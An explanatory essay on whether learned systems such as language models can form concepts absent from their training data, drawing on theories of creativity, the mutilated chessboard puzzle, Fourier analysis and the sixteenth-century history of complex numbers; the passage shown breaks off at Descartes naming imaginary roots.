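# Can learned systems form concepts their training data never contained?

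## Learned systems, training data and the question of new concepts

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or feedback rather than from hand-written rules. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. Others play board games or search for faster algorithms. All of them learn from text, code or experience, and it is an open question whether they can form concepts that this material never contained.

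Suppose a system is trained on all the mathematics that existed in 1500 and nothing later. To arrive at the square root of minus one, it would have to treat as a number something its sources rule out, and then find a use for it. Those sources already contain the rule that a negative times a negative is positive. Since a positive number squared is also positive, and zero squared is zero, no number in them has the square −1. By the standards of 1500, the correct answer is therefore that x² + 1 = 0 has no solution. Modern mathematics gives the equation two solutions, i and −i, because it admits another kind of number, with i² = −1. Oxford University Press (2015) remarked on its blog that students take a long time to get used to the rule about multiplying negatives, and are then told that i breaks it.

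Asking a current chatbot about complex numbers cannot show whether it could have invented them, because its training text is full of them. Some people have tried to avoid this problem by training models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests whether models built from historical text really lack knowledge of later events. Another attempt, described in the 2026 LessWrong forum post *can a language model discover heliocentrism*, began when a friend of the author remarked that a language model probably could not have invented complex numbers.

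Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Nature in 2026 that a year earlier people had suspected some fundamental obstruction would keep language models from ever going "beyond their training data". The phrase is loose, because any sentence that nobody has written before goes beyond the data in a weak sense, and models routinely write such sentences. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) sets a much higher bar by distinguishing computational discoveries from new conceptual ideas. Its example of a computational discovery is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made great progress on a hard problem that scientists already understood well. A conceptual idea, such as the square root of minus one, is one that people can grasp once somebody explains it in words, and can then build on.

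Forecasters care about the answer because many forecasts of rapid AI progress assume that AI systems will take over AI research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assesses whether its frontier models can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include AI. If progress in AI depends on new concepts and learned systems cannot form them, automated research would work through the consequences of existing ideas and then stall until a person supplied a new one.

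### Pretraining

A language model starts out as a network with random weights. The weights are numbers, anywhere from millions to more than a trillion of them, and together they fix what the network outputs for a given input. Pretraining gives them useful values. Developers gather text on the scale of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), strip out duplicates and junk, and train the network to predict each token from the tokens before it. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible like this:

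L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for all the weights. Training adjusts Θ in small steps to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The model's error on a token, measured in bits, is one bit if it gave the true next token a probability of one half, and about ten bits if it gave a probability of one in a thousand.

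Nobody has to label the training data, because the text itself contains the right answers. Predicting text well takes more than knowing which words tend to occur together. For example, the most reliable way to predict the last line of a worked sum is to do the sum. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the result of this training as rich representations of language, of relations between concepts and of knowledge about the world.

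Every text in the imagined 1500 model's corpus that discusses whether a square can be negative denies it. Weights that favoured a number with a negative square would therefore predict those texts less well, and pretraining would pull the model back towards its sources' opinion. But the same weights also have to capture algebraic procedures, such as expanding a bracket or moving a term across an equation, and these work just as well on an unfamiliar symbol as on a familiar one.

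The term "training data" also covers more than it once did. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) adds user data to the list. Outsiders cannot search such a collection, and as van Duijn and colleagues note, the companies behind commercial models seldom publish every element of their training. Outsiders therefore usually cannot check whether a concept that a commercial model produced was absent from its training data.

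### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Developers then train it on examples of instructions carried out properly and on people's judgements of which answers are better. For mathematics and code, they add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers can be checked by a program called a verifier. The model generates several attempts at a problem, and the verifier gives each correct answer +1 and each wrong one −1. An update to the weights then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used version, scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem.

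*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) defines the aim as maximising the average of r(o, a), where o is the model's output, a is the reference answer and r is the verifier's score. Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. *DéjàQ* (2026) includes this penalty in its definition, weighted by a number β.

Reinforcement learning gives an attempt full reward if its answer checks out, even if the attempt resembles nothing in the corpus. Since the model learns from its own attempts, it learns from text that no person wrote. This gives reinforcement learning a freedom that pretraining lacks, because pretraining trains the model to imitate the corpus.

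This freedom has limits. The model has to produce a good attempt before any reward can strengthen it. If every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same mark, and comparing them gives no basis for favouring one over another. The updates also tend to be conservative. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models go on learning, reports evidence that when there are many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours the one that departs least from the model's earlier behaviour. Hou and colleagues count this as a strength because the model forgets less, but it may be a drawback for someone who hopes for a break with the earlier behaviour.

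An answer key written in 1500 would give "no solution" for x² + 1 = 0, so a verifier that used it would mark the modern answer wrong. But a verifier that checks only the final number would reward working that included a strange intermediate step, as long as that final number was ordinary and correct.

How much this later training adds to pretraining is unsettled. Van Duijn and colleagues list as an open question whether a model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, and later training serves to find a good way of drawing it out.

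### Frozen weights, context and tools

Once training ends, developers normally freeze the weights and release the model. From then on, the model behaves like a fixed mathematical function that takes a prompt and returns an answer, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember the conversation only because the software around it sends the earlier exchanges back to the model with each new prompt.

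Asvin G., in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, compares language models with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. During a game, AlphaGo searches through possible continuations, using a trained network to pick out promising moves. The search does not change the network during the game, but its results are used to train the network between games. Asvin G. holds that a language model is always like AlphaGo in the middle of a game, with its concepts fixed while it reasons about a problem. A language model's weights do ordinarily stay fixed while it runs, but it does not follow that its concepts do. That depends on what the model can do with its context.

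A model's context is all the text it can use at one time: the instructions, any documents, and whatever it has written so far. A few worked examples in the context will change how the model answers without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. The benchmark *CL-bench* (2026) tests a demanding form of this, in which a model must use the context to acquire knowledge that its pretraining did not supply and apply that knowledge correctly.

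A visitor from the present could tell the model of 1500, in its prompt, that i is a number, that i² = −1, and that the ordinary rules of algebra hold for it. A competent model should then be able to combine this new concept with the algebra stored in its weights and work out that (1 + i)² = 1 + 2i − 1 = 2i. Models also write intermediate steps into their own context before they answer (chain of thought), so nothing in how they work prevents a model from writing that definition itself. It is unclear whether a model ever would, and whether anything would lead it to keep the definition afterwards.

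A model's context is also limited. Hou and colleagues point out that even windows of a million tokens or more are bounded, that models use the contents unevenly depending on position, and that anything outside the window is lost unless something has saved it. A frozen model therefore needs some outside help to keep working on a half-formed idea for ten years, as a mathematician can.

The help comes from the harness, ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools. One such tool is a code interpreter. Language models can often describe an algorithm correctly but then make mistakes when they carry it out themselves, so it works better to have the model write the program and the interpreter run it. Other tools store notes or whole procedures. Voyager, an agent that Hou and colleagues describe, writes pieces of code as it explores its environment and saves the useful ones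 in a library of skills for later tasks. With such storage, a definition that a model wrote down on Monday can be back in its context on Friday, even though its weights have not changed. So it matters whether a claim about what "the system" can do refers to the bare model or to the model with its harness.

A model's weights can also change during use. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) observes that when weights are fixed, experience of a hard problem can improve only the next prompt. Its method instead keeps training the weights on the model's own attempts at that one problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, places such methods between ordinary use and full retraining. It also describes variants with a periodic "sleep" phase, which moves what the model has learned in context into its long-term weights. An argument that assumes frozen weights applies to most models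 as people use them today, but would need more work to cover these methods.

### Verifiers, proof assistants and program synthesis

A verifier can be any procedure that checks a candidate answer automatically. In mathematics it may compare the answer with a known one; for code it usually runs the program against tests. Such checks take little compute, so a system can make thousands of bad attempts to find one good one. However, a verifier checks only what somebody thought to specify, so a faulty program will pass if the tests don't cover the fault.

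Comparing final answers can't verify a proof, because the argument itself has to be checked. Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. *Theorem Proving in Lean* sets out the standard that each inference and each step of a calculation must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, down to the axioms.

Lean is the proof assistant that comes up most often in work on AI and mathematics. Its users, human or machine, mostly write tactics, commands that build pieces of a proof automatically. Each tactic produces a fully spelled-out proof term, and a small central program called the kernel checks it. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic cannot make Lean accept a false theorem.

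An accepted proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in force. A person still has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician had in mind. The Lean manual's advice on checking proofs groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs that might be deliberately misleading. For high-risk cases, it recommends that someone write the theorem's statement separately, in a trusted setting. A tool named comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

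Lean allows new definitions, and its kernel checks proofs about a newly defined object the same way it checks proofs about whole numbers. The kernel does not assess whether the object was worth defining. A system rewarded only for accepted proofs therefore gains from a good definition exactly when the definition helps it complete a proof.

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification or fit a set of examples. A synthesiser given examples in which 1 yields 1, 2 yields 4 and 3 yields 9 might return a program that squares its input. Language models now do much of this work. Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public code, writes programs from descriptions in plain English. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, runs a loop in which a language model proposes programs, an evaluation function scores them, and the better ones go into the prompt for the next round.

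Programs are also relevant because every ordinary programming language can be extended by defining and naming new functions, which can then be called later. When a program synthesis system saves the functions it defines, anyone can identify what it added by comparing its initial and final lists of functions, whereas a language model's weights contain no such list.

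## What counts as a new concept

A program synthesis system that starts with addition and multiplication might save a function that doubles a number and adds one. The function would be new to the system, but hardly anyone would call it a conceptual advance, whereas the square root of minus one clearly was one. Philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians have drawn the line between such cases in different places, so whether a learned system has formed a new concept can depend on the definition used.

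### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The best-known scheme comes from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and gives "novel" two meanings. A psychologically creative idea is new to the person who has it, even if many others have had it before. A historically creative idea is new to everyone. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who, without having read *Macbeth*, compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is still imaginative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison before her.

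By the same standard, a model trained only on texts from before 1500 would be psychologically creative if it arrived at the imaginary unit i. That would show that learned systems can form concepts their training data never contained, even though the result would add nothing to mathematics.

Boden also describes three ways new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within a "conceptual space", an established style of thinking whose rules determine which ideas can occur in it. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of those rules, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. In Boden's example, the chemist Kekulé broke the rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms by proposing that benzene is a ring, and chemists spent many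 years exploring the possibilities this opened up.

An idea can be very surprising without being transformational. In 2016, AlphaGo astonished professional Go players with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies that move as exploratory because it followed the rules of Go. The paper classifies the invention of non-Euclidean geometry as transformational.

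The square root of minus one is harder to classify. Accepting it as a number means dropping the rule that no number has a negative square, and dropping a rule is transformation, although the idea looks like a combination of two familiar ones, taking a square root and the number −1. Boden concedes that there is no sharp boundary between exploration and transformation. Any rule change, however trivial, makes something possible that wasn't before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

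Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, separates the rules that determine which ideas belong to a conceptual space from the technique a particular creator uses to explore it. An expert organist and a beginner may agree on what counts as a harmony in the style of Bach, but only the organist can produce one at sight. An idea can therefore lie inside the space even if a given creator's technique never reaches it. Changing the rules may add only one dull idea to the space, so difficult exploration under the existing rules can be worth more than changing them.

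Wiggins concludes that transformation is a kind of exploration one level up, among possible sets of rules. Boden answers that exploration leaves all the initial rules unchanged, while transformation changes some of them, even if the higher-level rules that make the change stay fixed. Both descriptions can be true of the same process. A fixed training algorithm therefore does not by itself rule out transformation in a learned system, because a fixed procedure can still change lower-level rules.

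Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, try to measure how fundamental a rule is. They represent a science as a network in which each rule points to the rules it depends on, and axioms depend on nothing. A rule's "transformative potential" is the number of other rules that depend on it. They prove that the highest-scoring rule is always an axiom, because whatever depends on a rule also depends on the axioms beneath it. But a rule's score changes with how the theory is formulated. In Euclid's geometry, the parallel postulate could swap places with the theorem that a triangle's angles add up to 180°, since each follows from the other given the usual remaining axioms. The score also doesn't distinguish useful changes to an axiom from useless ones, because it counts only how many rules a change would disturb.

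In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi draw a related distinction in geometrical terms between interpolation (looking between known examples), extrapolation (looking beyond them) and hyperpolation (looking outside the dimensions in which they lie). Complex numbers are an almost literal example of hyperpolation, because i lies off the line on which mathematicians had placed every earlier number. Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that agents built on language models combine and explore but do not yet transform. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to test for transformation systematically, since a tester who designs the extra dimension has already done the creative part.

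### Implicit and explicit concepts

Asvin G. defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search landscape, meaning the tree of all sequences of moves a solver could make. Because this definition is based on a concept's effect on problem-solving, it avoids the question of how fundamental a rule is. An implicit concept is a learned pattern that guides the search among existing moves. AlphaGo's learned estimate of which moves are promising is one, because it changes the order in which the program examines moves without changing which moves are legal. An explicit concept has a name, can pass from one person to another, and adds moves or questions that the earlier language lacked.

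The mutilated chessboard, a puzzle from the 1940s, shows the difference. An ordinary chessboard has lost two diagonally opposite corners, leaving 62 of its 64 squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover all 62.

Someone who tries to lay the dominoes will fail, and each failure rules out one arrangement among a vast number. An implicit concept, such as a feel for which squares tend to end up stranded, would make the failures come sooner. The explicit concept of colour proves that every attempt must fail. Adjacent squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white square, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Counting colours takes one step, but someone who could only place dominoes could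 not take it.

The Königsberg bridge problem is a similar example. The city had four areas of land joined by seven bridges, and people wondered whether a walk could cross each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters an area has to leave it by another bridge, so every area except the first and last on the walk needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg, one area had five bridges and the others had three each. All four numbers are odd, so no such walk exists.

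Mathematicians now call the number of connections at a point its degree, and a network of points and connections a graph. These concepts were useful beyond the original puzzle. Asvin G. points to Euler's later result that, for any graph drawn on a sphere, the number of points minus the number of connections plus the number of regions is 2. For a grid that wraps around a ring-shaped surface, the same calculation gives 0. A question about counting thus turned out to be connected with the shapes of surfaces, which nobody could have noticed by thinking only in terms of bridges and walks. Asvin G. values concepts more for opening new questions than for compressing old answers, and regards a concept that helps with only one problem as closer to a trick.

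The chessboard also exposes a weakness in the account. Programs had already proved the impossibility for the ordinary board by brute force when Asvin G. wrote that nobody can discover it by trying placements more cleverly. In *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, McCarthy (1964) offered the puzzle as a challenge to theorem-proving programs and conjectured that it would be very difficult for them. *Creative Solutions to Problems* (McCarthy, 1999) reports that programs later solved it using 256 true-or-false variables, one for each square and each direction in which a domino might stick out from it. One program needed 5.3 seconds on a PC of the time.

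McCarthy calls those computer proofs non-creative. He defines a creative solution as one that involves concepts absent from the statement of the problem and from the general knowledge surrounding it. This definition applies to the solution, regardless of how the solver found it, and depends on the language used to pose the problem. For instance, one could object that the word "chessboard" already implies colours.

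The puzzle also set off an informal contest to find the least creative proof. Shmuel Winograd of IBM produced one without colours:

- The top row has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must stick out into the second row.
- Those dominoes take up an odd number of the second row's eight squares, which leaves an odd number. By the same reasoning, an odd number of vertical dominoes must stick out into the third row, and so on down the board.
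- The board has seven boundaries between rows, and seven odd numbers add up to an odd number. The total number of vertical dominoes is therefore odd.
- The same argument applied to columns makes the number of horizontal dominoes odd. Two odd numbers add up to an even number, but the covering needs 31 dominoes.

McCarthy judged this proof creative too. A problem may therefore need a new concept but not a particular one, and an experimenter who waits for a system to reinvent colouring could miss a proof like Winograd's.

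### Fanelli's rewiring of problems

A puzzle with one decisive trick is a poor guide to what happened when mathematicians adopted complex numbers or set theory, which changed how they approached many problems at once. Fanelli (2026), in *The Next Fourier Transform*, builds his definition on relations between problems. Luca Fanelli, a mathematician in Bilbao, writes c(P→Q) for the cost of transferring an effective way of thinking from problem P to problem Q in a given mathematical language. The cost is zero from a problem to itself. It may be low in one direction and high in the other. An innovation changes the language and so changes the costs:

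Δ(P,Q) = c_new(P→Q) − c_old(P→Q)

A negative Δ means that the transfer has become easier. Fanelli calls an innovation a conceptual revolution if it meets conditions of amplitude, breadth and persistence, which he applies to a family of problems chosen in advance:

- **Amplitude:** for at least one pair of problems, the cost changes by at least a threshold ε, in either direction.
- **Breadth:** the problems in such pairs make up at least a set fraction δ of the family.
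- **Persistence:** a core of these changes stays above ε as later mathematicians absorb the innovation, and this core still touches a set fraction of the family.

An innovation may also make it natural to pose problems that had no counterpart in the old language. Fanelli calls this "expansion" and treats it as an extra. Solving a famous problem is different, because it moves that problem from open to solved but may not change how hard it is to get from one to another of the remaining problems.

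His main example is Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of pure waves. Eighteenth-century mathematicians studying a vibrating string had an equation for its motion, a description of its pure vibrations, and several partial methods that did not fit together well. The change came when mathematicians began to treat the amount of each pure vibration in a given shape as general coordinates for functions. The same coordinates then worked for the flow of heat, and they turned differentiation into multiplication. Joseph Fourier did not invent the pure vibrations or the way to calculate their amounts.

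The definitions give very different results for this case. Most of the components were already in the literature, so someone looking for a previously unknown one might find little. Yet Fanelli considers it his model case of a conceptual revolution.

Fanelli also uses Fourier analysis as his example of a productive representation. A representation is the variables and structure in which someone writes a problem, and it determines which operations are easy. For example, adding up the digits of a number written in Arabic numerals shows whether it is divisible by 3, but Roman numerals offer no such shortcut. Fanelli requires that an operation on the original objects correspond to an operation on their representations, and that working with the representations bring a real advantage.

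The chessboard meets this condition. The pair (b, w) represents any set of squares by its number of black squares, b, and white squares, w. Laying a domino adds one to each number, so dominoes can take the pair from (0, 0) to (31, 31) but never to (30, 32). The pair leaves out where the squares are, so it cannot settle every covering problem. For example, two squares of opposite colour at far ends of the board give (1, 1), as do two adjacent squares, but a domino can cover only the adjacent ones.

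Fanelli describes three further mechanisms. *Structural mediation* introduces an object that connects problems. Évariste Galois, for example, linked whether a formula with roots can solve an equation to the symmetries among the equation's solutions. *Turning background into object* takes something everybody had assumed was fixed and lets it vary, as Bernhard Riemann did with the geometry of space. *Enlarging the admissible objects* adds new things to a theory so that an operation works more widely. Laurent Schwartz did this by extending the notion of a function so that everything in the larger class had a derivative. The number i fits most naturally here, since admitting it gives every number a square root.

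For AI, Fanelli proposes a narrower test that he calls representational escape. A system would have to:

- diagnose that several problems are hard because of the representation they share;
- replace that representation without being told which one to use;
- make transfers between several problems easier, beyond the task that prompted the change;
- produce something that others can understand and reuse on related problems.

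He also asks evaluators to state whether a representation is new to the prompt, to the system in that interaction, to the field, or to mathematics as a whole. A chatbot that applies Fourier analysis to a problem whose statement never mentioned it has introduced something new to the prompt, and perhaps useful, but it hasn't invented anything.

Transfer costs in Fanelli's framework have no natural units, and Fanelli assigns them no numbers, so they can help organise a historical argument but cannot yet settle one. Persistence also takes time to establish, so nobody can say whether a concept that a model produced last month meets the full definition. Fanelli accepts this and offers the escape criteria only as early evidence. But a model of 1500 that accepted i as a new number, without first diagnosing a faulty representation, might fail those criteria even though it had taken the step that matters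 most here.

### Four senses of "contained"

Fourier's case illustrates why it is hard to show that a concept was absent from the training data. In hindsight, people can often rebuild a new concept from materials that were already there. Logicians have two standard ways of doing this.

A definitional extension adds a new term that a reader can always replace with its definition. McCarthy defines the colour of a chessboard square as the remainder when the sum of its row and column numbers is divided by 2. The two missing corners, in row 1, column 1 and row 8, column 8, have the sums 2 and 16, so both have colour 0. Replacing "colour" with its definition throughout a proof gives a proof without the new term, so a definitional extension never makes a statement in the old vocabulary provable if it wasn't already.

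Definitions can, however, make proofs enormously shorter. Many theorem-proving programs use a rule called resolution, which takes "A or B" and "not-A or C" and concludes "B or C". According to *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021), any resolution proof of the chessboard result must grow exponentially with the size of the board, so brute force that works on an ordinary board soon becomes impractical on larger ones. Extended resolution adds only definitions, which let a new variable stand for an expression built from old ones. With well-chosen definitions, the proofs in *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) stay compact even for a board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares.

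Choosing the definitions is the hard part. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I*, a 2011 survey, reported that no known program used extended resolution, because researchers had almost no idea how to select new variables that would shorten a proof. Programs have since begun to generate extended-resolution proofs, but the compact ones for the largest boards depend on ideas that people supplied.

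Definitions of this kind cannot introduce i, because no ordinary number has a square of −1. Mathematicians instead use interpretation, which translates every statement about the new objects into a statement about old ones. For example, a mathematician can treat ¾ as the pair (3, 4), count (a, b) and (c, d) as the same fraction whenever ad = bc, and give rules for adding and multiplying pairs. Every truth about fractions then becomes a truth about whole numbers. Similarly, complex numbers can be interpreted as pairs of ordinary numbers, and non-Euclidean geometry can be interpreted within Euclidean geometry. But no such translation exists from the standard axioms of set theory into the ordinary arithmetic of whole numbers.

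Somebody could therefore say that the model of 1500 had complex numbers all along, since its texts described ordinary numbers and nothing stopped it from pairing them. Whether that is right depends on what "contained" means:

| Sense of "contained" | What it requires | Colouring, for a solver told only about rows, columns and dominoes | i, for a model trained on texts from before 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
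| Stated | Some text says it | No | No, and the texts deny it |
| Derivable | It follows logically from what the texts say | The impossibility of a covering follows | No: it follows that no number has the square −1 |
| Expressible | The existing vocabulary can define it | Yes, if the vocabulary includes sums and remainders | Yes, as a pair of ordinary numbers with a new rule for multiplying |
| Reachable by feasible search | A given system would find it with the time, computing power and feedback available | Depends on the system | Unknown |

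If "contained" means stated, a model goes beyond its data whenever it does a sum that nobody has written down. If it means derivable, the data contain every theorem that follows from known axioms, however hard it is to prove, but not the imaginary unit i. The broadest sense is expressible. A language model gives a nonzero probability to every token at every step, so its possible outputs include a textbook on complex numbers, as well as every possible textbook of nonsense.

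Reachability bears most directly on what a system will do, but it is also the hardest to establish. It depends on the system and its budget, much as Wiggins's organist can reach harmonies that the beginner cannot. More computing power, a better-trained search strategy, or a verifier that rewards partial progress can make a concept reachable without any change to the training data. One system's failure to find a concept therefore does not show that no learned system can.

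### Is all novelty recombination?

Some people think the search for new concepts is misguided because every new idea recombines old ones. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table supports this view. Chemists already knew the elements' atomic weights and that some elements behaved alike. Mendeleev combined these facts, found gaps in the table, and predicted the properties of an element that chemists discovered in 1875 and named gallium. If all discovery works this way, a system that is good enough at recombining needs no other ability to make discoveries. Others start from the same premise but conclude that language models never create anything, because they only recombine.

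*The paradox resolved?* quotes a 1990 passage in which Boden replies that anyone who calls an idea creative must identify the generative principles that could not have produced it. The claim that everything is recombination is likewise uninformative until someone specifies the pieces and the ways of joining them. If the pieces are letters, *Hamlet* is a recombination of the alphabet, which is true but explains nothing about Shakespeare.

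The claim that every new concept is a combination of old ones is substantive if the old concepts must keep their rules, but i is a counterexample. Harvey could call the heart a pump without changing the meaning of either word. But in the mathematics of 1500, every nonzero number was either positive or negative, and i, the number whose square is −1, is neither. Mathematicians had to drop that rule before "a number whose square is −1" made sense.

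Treating pairs of ordinary numbers as numbers in their own right, which can solve equations and appear in further calculations, is new even if, as a defender of recombination can argue, the pairs themselves break no rules. It is an ontological leap, a step that adds a kind of object, or changes what counts as an object, where the earlier conceptual language had no place for it. Colouring the chessboard was not an ontological leap, because it gave a new property to squares that everybody already accepted. Riemann's step was one, because the geometry of space became something mathematicians could vary and compare.

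The objection does defeat the popular argument that a model cannot make a leap because it recombines old material, since mathematicians also built their leaps out of materials they already had. But a system still has to find the right combination. Asvin G. gives the example of a ten-step proof with a hundred options at each step, which has 100¹⁰ possible paths, or a hundred billion billion. No system can try them all, so what it finds depends on how well its training guides it towards combinations that nobody has tried, including those that its sources rule out.

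## Complex numbers: objects accepted because calculation with them works

The square root of minus one entered mathematics in sixteenth-century Italy through cubic equations, in which the unknown appears cubed. Kirsti Andersen, a historian of mathematics, traces its early history in the 1999 English edition of Caspar Wessel's *On the Analytical Representation of Direction*. European mathematicians before 1600 generally looked only for positive solutions. They distrusted negative solutions and found the square root of a negative number even stranger.

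### Cardano's formula

In *Ars magna* (1545), the physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano gave a procedure for solving x³ = px + q, where p and q are positive. In modern notation it becomes a formula:

x = ∛(q/2 + √D) + ∛(q/2 − √D), where D = (q/2)² − (p/3)³

To derive it, suppose that x is the sum of two parts, u and v. Cubing the sum gives

(u + v)³ = 3uv(u + v) + u³ + v³

This has the same form as x³ = px + q, and the two match if 3uv = p and u³ + v³ = q. Then u³ and v³ have sum q and product (p/3)³, so they are the solutions of a quadratic equation, which mathematicians already knew how to solve. The solutions are q/2 + √D and q/2 − √D, and their cube roots are u and v.

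For x³ = 6x + 9, D is 20.25 − 8 = 12.25, and its square root is 3.5. The formula gives x = ∛(4.5 + 3.5) + ∛(4.5 − 3.5) = ∛8 + ∛1 = 3, which is a solution because 3³ = 27 and 6·3 + 9 = 27.

If (p/3)³ is larger than (q/2)², D is negative and has no real square root. Yet Cardano also stated without proof that x³ = px + q always has exactly one positive root. So a root existed in these cases, but the formula could not give it by ordinary arithmetic. Andersen notes that Cardano carefully avoided such cases in his examples.

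Cardano did calculate with the root of a negative number once, in a different problem that asks for 10 to be divided into two parts whose product is 40. Two real numbers that add up to 10 have a product of at most 25 (5 × 5). *On the history of negative and complex numbers interpretation* (2020) translates the passage in which Cardano calls the case obviously impossible. His usual method nevertheless gives the parts 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15, and he showed that their product is 25 − (−15) = 40. His Latin comment on this step is ambiguous. The Mathematical Association of America gives two translations, "putting aside mental tortures" and "the imaginary part being lost". Cardano may have been admitting discomfort, or merely pointing out that two terms cancel.

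### Bombelli's cubic

Rafael Bombelli took up the cases Cardano had avoided. In *L'Algebra* (1572) he considered x³ = 15x + 4, which has the root 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. Andersen thinks he clearly constructed the equation to have that root. It has two others, −2 + √3 and −2 − √3, both negative. Here D = 4 − 125 = −121, so Cardano's formula gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

Bombelli named the two square roots of −1 *più di meno* ("plus of minus") and *meno di meno* ("minus of minus"), and gave rules for multiplying them. *A brief tour through the history of complex numbers* (2019) prints these rules beside their modern equivalents. For example, *più di meno* times *più di meno* makes *meno*, or √−1 × √−1 = −1. With these rules and the ordinary way of multiplying out brackets, one can cube 2 + √−1:

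- (2 + √−1)² = 4 + 4√−1 − 1 = 3 + 4√−1
- (3 + 4√−1)(2 + √−1) = 6 + 3√−1 + 8√−1 − 4 = 2 + 11√−1

Since √−121 is 11√−1, the first cube root in the formula is 2 + √−1. In the same way, the second is 2 − √−1. Adding them makes the imaginary parts cancel:

x = (2 + √−1) + (2 − √−1) = 4

*The natures of numbers in and around Bombelli's L'algebra* (2010) treats this as the earliest recorded case of roots of negative numbers leading to a real solution of a real problem.

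"No solution" had been an acceptable answer to x² + 1 = 0, but it is a false answer to x³ = 15x + 4, because x = 4 is a solution. Mathematicians therefore had to accept either that a good formula failed for no visible reason, or that a calculation could use impossible quantities and still give the right result. Checking the result involves only whole numbers, so even someone who rejected √−1 had to accept it. Leibniz later said that imaginary roots were "founded on realities", which *Infinitesimals, Imaginaries, Ideals, and Fictions* (2013) takes to mean that their results could be checked independently.

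But trying 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn also finds the root 4, without imaginary numbers. A verifier that checked only the final answer would reward this as much as Bombelli's calculation. Mathematicians needed the new quantities because they wanted one formula to cover every case.

Knowing the root also made the cube roots easy to find. If they are a + b√−1 and a − b√−1, their sum, 2a, equals the known root, 4, so a = 2. Their product, a² + b², must equal p/3 = 5, so b = 1. For an equation such as x³ = 3x + 1, which has no whole number or fraction as a root, the same approach leads back to the original cubic. In 1843 Pierre Wantzel proved that cubics of this kind, with three real roots and whole-number coefficients, have no solution formula built only from real roots of real numbers. (Trigonometry can solve them another way, by dividing an angle into three.) Any formula of Cardano's type for these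 cubics therefore has to use imaginary numbers, but mathematicians could not prove this until almost three centuries after *Ars magna*.

### What Bombelli had and what he lacked

Bombelli did not start from nothing. He had:

- Cardano's formula, and the rule that a positive root always exists;
- the ordinary rules for signs and for multiplying out brackets;
- an equation whose answer he already knew;
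- Euclid's theory of expressions such as a + √b. *The restoration of Book X of the Elements* (2025) quotes the mathematician André Weil, who wrote that Bombelli closely imitated this theory and took from it his word for a complex number, *binomio*. Euclid's expressions also come in pairs that simplify when combined: (2 + √3)(2 − √3) = 1.

He lacked:

- a general method for finding the cube roots;
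- a general proof that the formula works, which Leibniz later gave;
- any account of what √−1 was, beyond the rules for using it;
- a guarantee that the rules would never lead to a contradiction;
- any important use for the new quantities outside cubic equations.

Almost everything on the first list was in print by 1545. The imagined model trained on the mathematics of 1500 would face a harder task than Bombelli did, because it would also have to discover the cubic formula. A fairer test would include *Ars magna* in the training data and leave out *L'Algebra*.

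### Two and a half centuries to acceptance

Simon Stevin, a Flemish mathematician, dismissed such expressions as useless in 1585. Albert Girard found the first wider use for them in 1629, when he stated that an equation of degree n, where n is the highest power of the unknown, has n roots. This is true only if complex roots count and repeated roots count more than once. Girard called the complex roots impossible, but valued them because they made his theorem true and showed when there were no more real roots to look for. René Descartes named them "imaginary" in 1637.

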